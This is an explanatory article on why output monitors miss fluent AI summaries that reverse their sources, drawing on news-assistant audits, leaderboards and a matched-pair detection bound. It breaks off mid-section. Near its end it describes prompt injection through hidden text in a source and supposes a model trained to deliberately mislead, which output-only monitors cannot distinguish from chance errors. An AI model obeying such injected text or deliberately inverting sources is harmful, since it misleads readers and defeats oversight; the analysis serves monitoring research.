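# Well-formed but wrong: why syntax-level monitors miss AI outputs that invert their sources

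## What do output monitors check, and what is an inverted summary?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People use these models to summarize documents they have no time to read, such as trial reports, earnings statements and meeting transcripts. Occasionally the summary states the opposite of what the document does. For example, a trial might find no benefit from a drug, but the summary reports that it found one. An *inverted summary* has this fault but is also *well-formed*, meaning fluent, grammatical and valid under whatever format the system requires.

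Companies that deploy language models often place automatic checks, called output monitors or guardrails, between the model and the reader. Some are *syntax-level* monitors, which check the text's form, wording or surface statistics but not whether its claims match the source. An inverted summary is well formed, so it passes these checks. Whether another kind of monitor does better depends largely on the information it receives.

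### How a model writes, and what a monitor does

A model works in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It starts from a prompt, here an instruction to summarise followed by the document itself. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, the surrounding software picks one token according to those probabilities and appends it to the text, and the calculation runs again on the slightly longer text. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SentGuard*, write a single step as

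$$y_t \sim p_\phi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_{<t}$ is everything the model has produced so far, $y_t$ is the next token and $\phi$ stands for the model's learned parameters. The document enters this formula only as part of $x$. It shifts the probabilities, usually a great deal, but no separate step compares the finished sentence with it.

A monitor is a second program that runs alongside this loop or after it. Yu and colleagues built one that is itself a language model and estimates the probability that the text so far is unsafe. The system sends the text to the user if that probability is below a chosen threshold, and otherwise blocks or revises it. Khatri (2026), in *Undercurrent*, describes a software library in which a check returns "continue", "flag" or "abort". A flag lets the text through and records a warning.

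Monitors also differ in when they act. The guard in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) labels each token as safe, unsafe or potentially controversial as the model produces it. Other guards wait for the complete response. Yu and colleagues object to both approaches, because a single token carries too little meaning for a stable judgement, and a guard that waits for the end may act after the reader has seen the text. Their system holds back each sentence until the guard has checked it. Better timing is of limited help with inverted summaries, because a monitor that has the entire summary may still lack the source document.

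A monitor's performance is measured by its *detection rate*, the share of bad outputs it flags, and its *false-alarm rate*, the share of good outputs it flags. Neither rate means much alone, since a monitor that flags every output has a detection rate of 100%. Across five benchmarks of harmful content, the guard that Yu and colleagues trained flagged 90.5% of unsafe responses within their first two sentences, and 7.41% of safe responses at some point. On one of those benchmarks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, used as a guard, caught 77.92% of unsafe responses within two sentences but flagged 24.55% of safe ones. Meta's LlamaGuard4 caught only 56.38% of unsafe responses but flagged 6.37% of safe ones.

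The rarity of the fault matters too. Suppose that 10 summaries in 1,000 are bad, and that a monitor flags 90.5% of bad summaries and 7.41% of good ones. It catches about 9 of the 10. It also flags about 73 of the 990 good ones, so roughly eight alarms in nine are false. (Those rates are for harmful content, and there is no reason to expect the same ones for inversions.)

### What a monitor can read

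The simplest check covers only format. If a hospital's software expects a record with a text field called "finding", a few lines of code can confirm that the output parses, that the field exists and that it contains text. This property, called *schema validity*, doesn't depend on what the text means.

Other checks look at the tokens themselves. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, sells configurable filters for language models, and its *Create your guardrail* lists several of this kind. Word filters block exact matches, such as profanity or a competitor's name. Pattern filters find strings with a fixed format, such as account numbers, and can mask them instead of blocking the whole response.

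A monitor can also use the model's *confidence*, meaning the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens it produced. A run of improbable tokens may indicate a guess. A related method asks the model the same question several times and measures how often the answers contradict each other. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this with five answers per question in *Beyond "Made with AI"*. They note that the method cannot detect a false answer that recurs in every sample.

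A model computes its probabilities from its *activations*, the numbers that its internal layers produce on the way to each token. An activation probe is a small classifier trained on these numbers. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) explain that a probe needs much less computation than a second language model because the first model has already computed the activations, so only the probe itself has to be run. A probe can also raise an alarm before the model produces its first word. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) identifies this early warning as the distinctive use of probes in catching false statements, and recommends combining them with confidence scores.

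Other monitors classify the meaning of the output. The AWS filters include categories such as hate and violence, and a customer can add forbidden topics (a bank might forbid investment advice). These classifiers can be very capable, but they check for harmful or off-limits text, so they aren't designed to flag a sentence like "the drug reduced deaths", even if it inverts the source.

Finally, a monitor can read the output together with its source. AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* describes a commercial example. The check requires the source, the user's question and the model's response. If the source is "London is the capital of UK. Tokyo is the capital of Japan" and the response names London as the capital of Japan, the response should get a low grounding score. The customer sets a minimum score, such as 0.7, and chooses whether to block responses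 below it or only report them. By default, AWS does not run its word, topic and harm filters on text the customer has marked as the grounding source. Even if the customer turns on all of those filters and supplies the document, AWS does not compare the summary with the document unless the grounding check is also on.

Checks on format, tokens and confidence count as syntax-level. Confidence is a borderline case because the model computed the probabilities with the document in its prompt, so they may carry some trace of it. But they measure how likely the words were, not whether the document supports them. A harm classifier goes beyond syntax but is still an *output-only* monitor, meaning any check, however capable, that has access to the output but not the source. The grounding check is a *source-comparing checker*, which reads both texts and judges whether the source supports the output.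 A program that counts the words a summary shares with its document also reads both texts, but it remains syntax-level because it doesn't judge claims. Activations fall outside these categories because they record the model's computation rather than a property of the text.

Some systems check both syntax and faithfulness. *SATIR* (Zhou, Jin and colleagues, 2026) translates the entry criteria of clinical trials into formal logic. It tests every generated fragment for correct syntax and, separately, for faithfulness to the original wording, including its polarity. A criterion with flipped polarity would still be valid code, but it would match a trial with patients who should be excluded.

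### An example, and its relatives

The following three sentences are invented.

- Source: "The trial found that the drug did not reduce deaths."
- Faithful summary: "Mortality was no lower among patients given the medicine."
- Inverted summary: "The trial found that the drug did reduce deaths."

The inverted summary differs from the source by one missing word. It contains no spelling mistakes or forbidden terms, and nothing in it violates a schema. Token-by-token writing could produce it because both "not" and "reduce" are grammatical after "The trial found that the drug did", and the rest of the sentence follows smoothly from "reduce". If the trial had found the opposite, the same sentence would have been accurate. The proof that some monitors must fail on this summary is based on that fact.

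Inversion is one of several ways to misreport a document. *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov, 2021) sorts the errors in machine-written summaries into seven types and illustrates them with a short article about the first Ebola vaccine. *InFi-Check* (2026) uses a similar scheme, with pairs of original and altered sentences. The table draws on both.

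| Error | In the source | In the summary | Example from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inversion | The US drug regulator approved the Ebola vaccine | The regulator rejected it | Pagnoni and colleagues |
| Swapped names or roles | The vaccine approved in 2019 was for Ebola | It was for COVID-19 | Pagnoni and colleagues |
| Changed numbers | 10 students and 2 teachers died | 2 students and 10 teachers died | *InFi-Check* |
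| Dropped qualifier | Film takings should still reach $9 billion | Takings reached $9 billion | *InFi-Check* |
| Omission that reverses the message | The drug lowered blood pressure but did not reduce deaths | The drug lowered blood pressure | Invented |
| Invented addition | Trials of a COVID-19 vaccine have started | China has started trials of a COVID-19 vaccine | Pagnoni and colleagues |

The categories are not sharply separated. Swapping the roles in "the drug outperformed the placebo" also produces an inversion. For summaries of conversations, the error types in *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026) include swapped speakers, missing turns, and a speaker's opinion presented as fact, which amounts to dropping the qualifier "she said". Omission is hard to classify because every sentence in the summary can be correct while a reader still comes away with the wrong message.

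Pagnoni and colleagues distinguish seven types of error, and only one, the grammatical error, is a fault of form that a syntax check is suited to catch. In their sample, grammatical errors already made up a smaller share of the mistakes made by transformers, the design behind today's language models, than of those made by older recurrent networks.

### Faithful to the source, or true of the world

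A summary is *faithful* when its source supports its claims and its selection of material does not change the source's message. Support here means *entailment*, so a claim is supported if it must be true whenever the source is true. This definition compares the summary only with its source, not with the outside world. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a document that places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars. If a model must answer from that document and says the Games were in Paris, its answer is true but unfaithful.

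The inverted summary of the drug trial could also be true. Suppose the drug does save lives, but the trial was too small to show it. The summary would still mislead a doctor who wants to know what the trial found.

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) generalizes this. Under its definition, a claim is true, false or unknown only relative to a reference and a rule for settling conflicts between sources. For a summary, the reference is the document being summarized, and no other source can override it. In the paper's example, a company had quarterly revenue of $2.1 billion, short of the $2.3 billion that analysts expected. The faulty summary gives the correct revenue but says the company exceeded expectations, so a spot check of the revenue figure would miss the error.

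Such errors are usually called "hallucinations", but the term covers more than inversion, and researchers categorize hallucinations differently. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, call a hallucination *intrinsic* if it misuses material from the document and *extrinsic* if it adds material that a reader could not infer from it. Bang and colleagues redefine the extrinsic kind as inconsistency with the model's training data. Inversions are intrinsic under either definition. Maynez and colleagues do not require strict faithfulness. They accept correct additions, such as the year of an election that the article left out, but not summaries that misrepresent the document.

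### Why fluency misleads

Readers have long had reason to treat good writing as a sign of care. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, measured the value of this sign on Freelancer.com, where programmers send employers short written proposals. Before language models were widely used, a proposal one standard deviation better tailored to the job raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as lowering the bid by $26. Bids in their sample ranged from $30 to $250. Tailoring took effort, and that effort predicted whether the worker would finish the job. After language models spread, employers' willingness to pay for tailored proposals fell sharply, and the proposals no longer predicted success. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) describes the same loss in science, where a polished manuscript once suggested that its author had at least spent time on the presentation.

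Language models produce well-formed text whether or not the content is right, partly because of how they are trained. Maynez and colleagues point out that most summarisation systems of the time learned by maximising the probability of a reference summary word by word, which does not necessarily reward faithfulness. This objective gives the word "not" no more weight than any other word. Developers have since added training on human ratings, but Zhang and colleagues argue that this can make the problem worse by rewarding text that sounds plausible.

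Zhang and colleagues also tested readers. When the 81 participants saw only the text, they gave fluent fabrications a mean rating of 6.28 and accurate summaries 5.78, a difference that could easily be chance. When an indicator beside each text showed how much verified evidence supported it, participants rated accurate texts 4.15 points higher than fabricated ones. The researchers had set the indicator by hand, high for accurate summaries and empty for fabricated ones, so the experiment measures how people respond to a correct signal but doesn't test whether software can supply one.

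## How often do AI summaries misreport their sources, and why?

AI summaries misreport their sources fairly often. The main published tests measure broad faults, such as factual errors, unsupported claims or overly general conclusions, at rates from about 3% to over 70%, depending on the fault, the model and the test. They don't count inversions separately, so the proportion of inversions is unknown.

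### Answers to questions about the news

In December 2024 the BBC put 100 questions about the news to four AI assistants (ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity) and asked them to use BBC articles where possible. BBC journalists who knew the subjects rated the answers. *Representation of BBC News content in AI Assistants* (2025) reports that 51% of the answers had a significant problem of some kind, and that 19% of the answers that cited BBC content introduced a factual error. Some of these errors were small, such as giving the Chrome browser a market share of 61% instead of 64.6%, but one answer understated the number of prisoners released early in the UK by a factor of three.

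The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, then joined the BBC in a larger test. Journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries collected 2,709 answers from the free versions of the same assistants in May and June 2025, then rated them. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (EBU and BBC, 2025) reports that 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem. Sourcing problems were the most common (31%), followed by problems with accuracy (20%) and missing context (14%). Gemini's overall rate was far higher than the others', at 76%, mainly because of its sourcing. The rate of accuracy problems varied little among the four assistants, from 18% to 22%.

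Neither the sourcing figure nor the accuracy figure measures how often summaries misreport their sources. A correct answer with no link counts as a sourcing problem, and an inaccurate answer can be faithful to a bad source. Asked for the latest on Scottish independence, Copilot relied on a BBC page from 2022 and described Nicola Sturgeon as First Minister, which she no longer was. The BBC noted that in such cases the assistants had accurately summarized statements that were once true. In another answer, Copilot described plain-clothes police operations against shoplifters but cited a BBC article that didn't mention them. Some of the details seem to have come from a police website that Copilot did not cite.

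There are signs of improvement. Among answers that BBC journalists rated, the share with any significant problem fell from 51% in the first test to 37% in the second, a drop unlikely to be due to chance. The share with significant accuracy problems fell only from 31% to 25%, which could be due to chance in samples of 362 and 237 answers. The two tests also used different versions of some assistants. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the 45% figure from the 2025 results, alongside a survey in which 10% of respondents used chatbots for news.

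### Summaries of a document the model already has

An assistant that searches the web can go wrong by choosing a poor source. To rule this out, a tester can give the model one document and ask only for a summary. Vectara, a company that sells software for detecting hallucinations, does this for its public leaderboard. The version it launched in late 2025 uses more than 7,700 articles, ranging from news stories to technical manuals, some as long as 32,000 tokens. Vectara tells the model to use only the information in the passage and to keep the summary under 20% of the original length. Vectara's own detector scores each summary between 0 and 1, and a summary that scores below 0.5 counts as a hallucination.

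Gemini-2.5-flash-lite, a small and cheap model, had the lowest rate at launch, 3.3%. Several more capable models did worse, including Gemini-3-pro at 13.6% and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-4, all above 10%. Their developers have since released newer models. Rates were higher for technical articles than for simple ones and tended to rise with article length.

These are rates per summary, so a summary with one invented detail counts the same as one that reverses the main conclusion. Vectara doesn't break the errors down by type, but *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), by researchers at Vectara and three universities, mentions that models frequently add unsupported information or contradict what they were given, even when they have the relevant text. (RAG, retrieval-augmented generation, means supplying a model with documents to answer from.) Contradictions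 are the closest category to inversions in this literature, but they also include wrong names and numbers.

The leaderboard also depends on the detector's accuracy, because false alarms count towards the measured rate. If, hypothetically, 3% of summaries are unfaithful, a detector that catches 80% of those but also flags 5% of the faithful ones would give a measured rate of about 7%.

### Overstatement in summaries of research

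A summary can also get the direction of a finding right but make it sound more general than it was. Peters and Chin-Yee looked for this in 4,900 summaries by 10 models in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025). The models summarized 200 abstracts from science and medical journals, and some also summarized 100 full articles, mostly more than once and with different settings. They tested the older models from early 2024 and the newer ones in March 2025.

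They looked for three changes. A summary might turn a result about particular patients into a claim about a whole category ("parental warmth is protective"). It might change the past tense to the present, which makes a result from one sample sound like a general fact. Or it might turn a description into a recommendation. For example, one trial found that two weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, with no effect on body mass index. LLaMA 3.3's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for them and left out the doses, the 26 weeks and the lack of effect on body mass index.

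When given a plain request to summarize 100 medical abstracts, LLaMA 3.3 introduced a broader conclusion in 71% of cases, compared with 48% for ChatGPT-4o, 29% for DeepSeek and 14% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Summaries by the Claude models were not statistically more likely than the original abstracts to contain general conclusions.

The researchers also compared summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek with summaries of the same 100 medical articles that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds of a general conclusion were almost five times as high in the AI summaries. (Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't.) The comparison included none of the Claude models, so it probably makes AI summaries in general look worse than they were.

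Peters and Chin-Yee judged summaries against the original text, not against other evidence that might justify the broader claim, so these figures are not rates of false summaries. A change of tense is enough to count, and many readers would not be misled by it. Peters and Chin-Yee did not count inversions.

| Test | Task | What counted as an error | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBC | News questions, December 2024 | Factual error in an answer citing the BBC | 19% |
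| EBU and BBC | News questions, May–June 2025 | Significant accuracy problem | 20% |
| Vectara | Summaries of supplied articles, late 2025 | Detector score below 0.5 | 3.3% for the best model, 13.6% for Gemini-3-pro |
| Peters and Chin-Yee | Summaries of medical abstracts, March 2025 | Conclusion broader than the original | 14% to 71%, with a plain prompt |

The first row gives a rough upper limit on how often answers inverted their sources. If the BBC's journalists caught every inversion of a BBC article, at most 19% of the answers that cited BBC articles contained one. The true share was probably much lower, because many of the errors in the report are wrong dates and numbers. The limit applies to four products in December 2024 and can't be assumed to hold for current ones.

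### Documented cases

The clearest inversion in the two news reports comes from the BBC test, where Gemini said that the UK's National Health Service (NHS) advises smokers to quit by methods other than vaping. The NHS recommends vaping as a way to quit. A BBC article that Gemini cited elsewhere in the same answer made this clear and mentioned free vaping kits for smokers. The false sentence was grammatical and sounded like ordinary medical caution.

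In another error from that test, Copilot said that Gisèle Pelicot, a French rape survivor, uncovered the crimes against her after she began to have blackouts and memory loss. According to the BBC article it cited, she learned of the crimes from the police, who had found videos on her husband's devices. Copilot's answer credited her with the police's discovery and added a plausible reason for the false version.

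The EBU and BBC describe a subtler distortion. Asked how Donald Trump had calculated his tariffs, Gemini answered that the tariffs on Canada and Mexico applied to certain goods, "including fentanyl-related items". According to the White House page it cited, the tariffs punished the two countries for failing to act against fentanyl trafficking. Gemini's answer still linked the tariffs to fentanyl, but it presented the reason for them as one of the goods being taxed.

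An AI can deny a true statement without inverting a source. When journalists asked Gemini why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, it answered that they had not been and suggested that the user was thinking of a science fiction film. But two astronauts had spent nine months on the International Space Station instead of the planned eight days. Gemini gave the Portuguese broadcaster RTP a very similar answer and cited no sources, so that answer had no document to invert.

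Errors also occur outside these tests. Apple paused its summaries of news notifications after the BBC alerted it to glaring errors, WLS-AM (2025) reported. This setting is risky because a notification is often all that a person reads of a story.

### Why a summary comes out reversed

Most of this evidence comes from studies that measured errors but did not test their causes. Peters and Chin-Yee varied the prompt and one technical setting, but only to see the effect on overstatement. Explanations of inversion rest mainly on individual cases and on how models produce text.

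One explanation is that a model can reverse a claim while rephrasing it. An abstract in the sample of Peters and Chin-Yee reported that patients had more blood clots after hip or knee surgery with aspirin than with enoxaparin. LLaMA 3.3's summary was that enoxaparin is more effective than aspirin at preventing clots. It swapped the order of the drugs and replaced "more clots" with "more effective", and together these changes preserve the finding. (The researchers counted the summary as an overgeneralization because it presents one trial's result as a general truth.) Either change alone would have reversed the finding, and the sentence would have read just as smoothly. Dropping a "not" has the same effect. None of these studies measured how often models make such mistakes.

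Chance also plays a part. The software that picks each token has a setting called *temperature*, which controls how random the choice is. At temperature $T$, a token to which the model gave probability $p_i$ gets the new probability

$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Suppose a model has written "The trial found that the drug did" and gives "not" a 97% probability of being the next word and "reduce" 3%. At a temperature of 1, the software picks "reduce", and so inverts the finding, in 30 out of 1,000 summaries. At 0.7, it does so in about 7 out of 1,000. As the temperature approaches 0, it always picks "not".

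Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of an overgeneralized conclusion were 76% lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7. That result may not hold for inversions, because a low temperature helps only if the model gives the right word the highest probability. If the wrong word is more probable, a temperature of 0 produces the error every time.

What a model learned in training may also override the document it is summarizing. In May 2025, Gemini presented Trump's re-election as a future possibility, although the White House page it cited had the correct information. Training data from before the election would explain the error, but the EBU and BBC did not test this. A proper test would change a fact in the document, for example by placing the 2024 Olympics on Mars, and check whether the summary followed the change.

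Conflicting sources are another likely cause. When asked who the pope was, Copilot named Francis as the current pope and then gave the date of his death. The Finnish broadcaster Yle, which took part in the study, said assistants often combine articles from different times into one misleading account. The error rates fit this explanation. Of the answers about the Myanmar earthquake's death toll, which kept changing, 47% had a significant problem other than sourcing, compared with 9% of those about the number of countries hosting the 2026 World Cup. A summary that follows an early article will invert a later one that reaches the opposite conclusion.

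Summaries must also leave things out, and an exception is easy to lose. In the BBC test, ChatGPT and Perplexity both described an energy price cap increase as applying to the whole UK. The BBC article they both cited stated that the cap does not apply in Northern Ireland, so for readers there the answer was the opposite of the truth.

Vectara found higher error rates for longer articles, which may be because longer summaries make more claims rather than because compression causes errors. The prompt allows longer summaries for longer articles, so models need not compress them more severely. If each claim has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, a summary with 5 claims has about a 5% chance of containing an error, and one with 20 claims has about an 18% chance.

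Training may also encourage overstatement. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that the people who rate answers during training prefer confident, broad statements to careful ones, though they did not test this. The hypothesis fits their finding that most of the newer models in their sample overgeneralized more than the older ones, but it doesn't explain why the Claude models did so much better.

Asking models for accuracy does not reliably help. When the prompt told them not to introduce inaccuracies, the odds of a general conclusion roughly doubled. DeepSeek's rate of overgeneralization on the medical abstracts rose from 29% to 67%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 14% to 8%. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest the overall effect may resemble what happens when people try not to think of a pink elephant and end up thinking of one.

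Finally, someone may have planted instructions to the model in the source, an attack called *prompt injection*. They might, for example, add a sentence in white letters on a white page instructing the model to describe the results as positive. The attack can work because the model receives the document and the user's request in the same prompt. None of the tests above included such instructions, so they don't measure how often these attacks succeed.

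In a prompt injection, a person intends the inversion. A model could also invert a source deliberately, if its training had led it to mislead its users. In either case the output might be "The trial found that the drug did reduce deaths", the same sentence the software could produce by dropping a "not" by chance. To tell these causes apart, an investigator would need other evidence, such as the source document, the full prompt or a record of the model's computation.

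## Can a monitor that reads only the output detect an inversion?

A monitor that reads only the output can detect some inversions, but even a highly capable one must miss others. An inverted summary of one document can be word for word the same as an accurate summary of another, and the text doesn't show which document it came from. The monitor can look for implausible claims or for wording unlike that of accurate summaries, but neither clue helps much when a fluent model summarizes a surprising new finding or a private document.

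### The matched-pair argument

A *matched pair* is two sources with opposite conclusions, such that one summary is faithful to the first and inverts the second. The drug trial gives an example:

- Source A: "The trial found that deaths were lower among patients given the drug."
- Source B: "The trial found that the drug did not reduce deaths."
- Summary: "The trial found that the drug did reduce deaths."

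The summary is faithful to source A but inverts source B. An output-only monitor receives the same sentence whichever source the model was given, so it either raises a false alarm on A by flagging the sentence or misses the inversion of B by passing it. Deciding partly at random doesn't help, because a monitor that flags the sentence 30% of the time does so for both sources. Over any set of such matched pairs, the detection rate therefore equals the false-alarm rate.

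Researchers use such pairs to test whether a checker compares a claim with its evidence. *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence* (Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay, 2021) collects more than 100,000 Wikipedia edits that changed a fact. One article said that spayed animals tend to gain weight, until an editor changed it to call this a superstition. The claim "Spayed animals gain weight" agrees with the old version and contradicts the new one. A classifier trained on the claims alone was right 50% of the time, no better than always answering "supported". On an earlier dataset without such pairs, a claim-only classifier had reached 61.7%, because people had worded true and false claims differently. *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* (2019) had already used a smaller test of this kind, and classifiers trained on the earlier dataset did worse on it.

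*SciTrue* (2026) describes a newer test that pairs each claim from a research paper with a table or figure that supports it and a minimally altered copy that refutes it. A checker gets credit for a pair only if it judges the claim correctly against both versions. A monitor that ignored the evidence and always gave the same claim the same answer would score zero. If it instead flagged claims at random each time with probability $p$, it would get both right with probability $p(1-p)$, at most 25%.

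More training data would not solve the problem. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) treats the correct statements as an unknown set. A detector that sees only correct examples can succeed in the long run only if those examples are enough to identify the set. A detector that also sees examples labelled incorrect can always succeed eventually. But both results assume that each statement is either correct or incorrect, and the summary in a matched pair would appear in the training data with both labels.

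### The general bound

Real summaries don't come in perfectly balanced pairs, so an output-only monitor can often do somewhat better than chance. How much better depends on how much unfaithful outputs, as a group, differ from faithful ones.

Let $P(y)$ be the probability that an unfaithful output is the text $y$, and $Q(y)$ the probability that a faithful output is $y$. Let $m(y)$ be the probability that the monitor flags $y$. The detection rate $D$ is the average of $m$ over unfaithful outputs, and the false-alarm rate $F$ is its average over faithful ones. Then

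$$D - F = \sum_y m(y)\,[P(y) - Q(y)] \;\le\; \sum_{y:\,P(y) > Q(y)} [P(y) - Q(y)] = \mathrm{TV}(P, Q)$$

The inequality holds because the monitor's best strategy is to flag every text that is more common among unfaithful outputs and pass the rest. The quantity on the right is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to the same set of texts. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no text in common.

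This inequality is standard in statistics. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) applied it to software for distinguishing AI writing from human writing, and *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (Garland, 2026) extended the analysis to students with different writing styles. The same mathematics applies to distinguishing faithful summaries from unfaithful ones.

Suppose 60% of the trials in a field find no benefit and 40% find one. A model summarizes each trial with one of two sentences, and it inverts both results equally often.

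| Summary | Share of faithful summaries | Share of inverted summaries |
|---|---|---|
| "The drug did not reduce deaths" | 60% | 40% |
| "The drug did reduce deaths" | 40% | 60% |

The total variation distance is 0.2. The best monitor flags every summary that reports a benefit. It catches 60% of the inversions but also flags 40% of the faithful summaries. Any monitor that caught 90% of the inversions would have to flag at least 70% of the faithful summaries. If half the trials had found a benefit, the distance would be zero, as with matched pairs.

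The best rule also depends on the field. If 80% of trials found a benefit, a monitor that flagged every reported benefit would catch only 20% of inversions and flag 80% of faithful summaries. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, makes a similar point about detectors of AI writing, which can do very well on the kind of text they were developed for and badly on another kind.

Schnell also stresses that the limit applies to a particular observation, so a detector with more information has a different limit. If a monitor receives both the source and the summary, and the source settles whether the summary is faithful, no source-summary pair can be both faithful and unfaithful. The distance between the two groups of pairs is then 1, and the bound no longer rules out perfect detection. A checker may still use the source poorly. When Schuster and colleagues switched the evidence for a claim, a classifier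 trained on the older dataset changed its verdict in only 56% of cases.

The distance is hard to measure for real summaries. Garland notes that if a classifier has accuracy $a$ on equal numbers of each group, the distance is at least $2a - 1$. An accuracy of 80% would mean a distance of at least 0.6. A low accuracy proves much less, since a better classifier might find differences this one missed.

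### What world knowledge adds

One such difference is plausibility. For example, a monitor that had learned the NHS's public advice on quitting smoking could have flagged Gemini's error about vaping without reading the BBC article.

Models can judge many claims this way. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models could separate true from false claims without looking anything up. GPT-4.1 averaged 84.0 across nine datasets, which means that, given one true and one false claim, it would rate the false one as more doubtful about 84% of the time. Chance is 50%. Three much smaller models averaged only 77.5, even with web search results.

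These scores measure knowledge of the world, not faithfulness to the source. A monitor with perfect knowledge of medicine would approve a summary that reported a failed trial of an effective drug as a success. *Mycelium* (2026), a study of hallucination detection, warns that scores from different benchmarks are comparable only if, among other conditions, the benchmarks require detectors to find the same thing.

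A monitor may also lack the knowledge needed to detect an inversion. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) tested models on facts that had changed after their training data ended. Without web search, GPT-5.6 Luna answered 24 of 103 open questions correctly. Search would help a monitor with public facts like these, but not with the minutes of a private meeting. If the minutes record that a board rejected a merger and the summary states that the board approved it, an outsider may find both versions equally plausible.

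New findings are sometimes predictable, however. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) altered abstracts of recent neuroscience papers so that the results were substantially different. Language models picked the original over the altered version 81.4% of the time, compared with 63.4% for human experts. This test comes close to measuring whether a model can recognize an inversion of a finding it has never seen.

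But the models had advantages that a monitor would lack. They compared two versions, whereas a monitor gets only one. They also had the study's background and methods, and did much worse when given only the sentences with the results, which may be nearly all that a short summary contains.

More recent models have had similar success in another field. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked five models to predict how changes to a machine-learning program would affect its score. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall for 82% of the changes, and the weakest model, Kimi K3, did so for 69%. These models also had more information than most summaries provide, including the program's code and its previous score.

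Even a monitor that predicts 82% of findings correctly would work poorly. Suppose it flags every summary that contradicts its prediction, and predictable and surprising findings are inverted equally often. It would catch 82% of inversions but also flag 18% of faithful summaries. With 10 inversions in 1,000 summaries, it would catch about 8 and raise about 178 false alarms.

The monitor would make all of its mistakes on surprising findings, which are often the main reason to read a study. If doctors expect a drug to work and a trial finds that it doesn't, the monitor flags the accurate summary and passes the inverted one, which says the drug works.

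The monitor could raise fewer false alarms by flagging only when it was confident, if it was more often right when more confident. Luo and colleagues found this pattern in the models they tested. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) found no such pattern in models' predictions of the results of 405 recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. Accuracy ranged from 14% to 26% and was about 20% however confident the models were. Human experts also averaged about 20%, but their accuracy rose from about 5% on the outcomes they considered least predictable to about 80% on those they considered most predictable. The questions were harder than a choice between two abstracts, and some asked for numbers, so the low scores don't show that models would be equally bad at judging the direction of a result. The study also predates the newest models.

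### Traces in the writing

A monitor might be able to detect inversions without information about the subject if faithful and unfaithful text were written differently. Some benchmarks contain such differences, but these may come from how the benchmarks were made.

In *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Chundru and Biswas (2026) trained a detector on examples that included the source, then tested it with and without the source. They used HaluEval, a benchmark in which ChatGPT was instructed to write the false answers and summaries. They measured performance with F1, which combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct. Half the examples were false, so a detector that flagged everything would score about 0.67.

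| Task | F1 with the source | F1 without it |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Dialogue | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Summarization | 0.96 | 0.73 |

The detector spotted false answers to questions almost as well without the source, probably because many contained implausible names or numbers. For summaries, it did only slightly better without the source than if it had flagged everything. A detector trained on summaries without their sources might have done better, since this one had learned to rely on the source.

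Results on HaluEval may not apply to ordinary errors. In *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, Marín (2026) tested a simple method for picking the correct answer from a pair without a source. It succeeded on 88% to 97% of the HaluEval pairs, depending on the software used to compare the texts. When a person who didn't know the answers wrote the false ones from memory, the method succeeded on only 69% to 78%.

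Marín's explanation is that models leave traces in their writing when told to produce something false. But when Marín told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write plausible false answers to the same questions, the method succeeded 73% to 76% of the time, about the same as for the human answers. The traces may therefore be specific to HaluEval rather than common to all text written on instruction.

Style can mislead in other ways. On a benchmark of common misconceptions, one classifier Marín tested did better than chance, apparently because the true answers were longer and more cautious. Such a classifier would probably pass a long, cautious summary that inverted its source.

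An accidental inversion may leave no trace of this kind, because it comes from the same model, prompt and settings as a faithful summary would.

A longer summary may contradict itself, and a monitor can detect that without the source. For example, the summary might include both the claim that the drug reduced deaths and the fact that 12% of patients died in each group. But the model may leave out the death rates or change them to match the false claim.

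### When a program can compute the answer

*Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* (Huang and Deng, 2026) studies systems in which a language model translates a user's question into a logical formula and passes it to a *solver*, a program that determines whether the formula can be true. The solver returns a verdict, "satisfiable" or "unsatisfiable", along with a certificate that another program can check. A language model then explains the result to the user in prose. The certificate guarantees the verdict but not the explanation, a weakness Huang and Deng call the *narration gap*.

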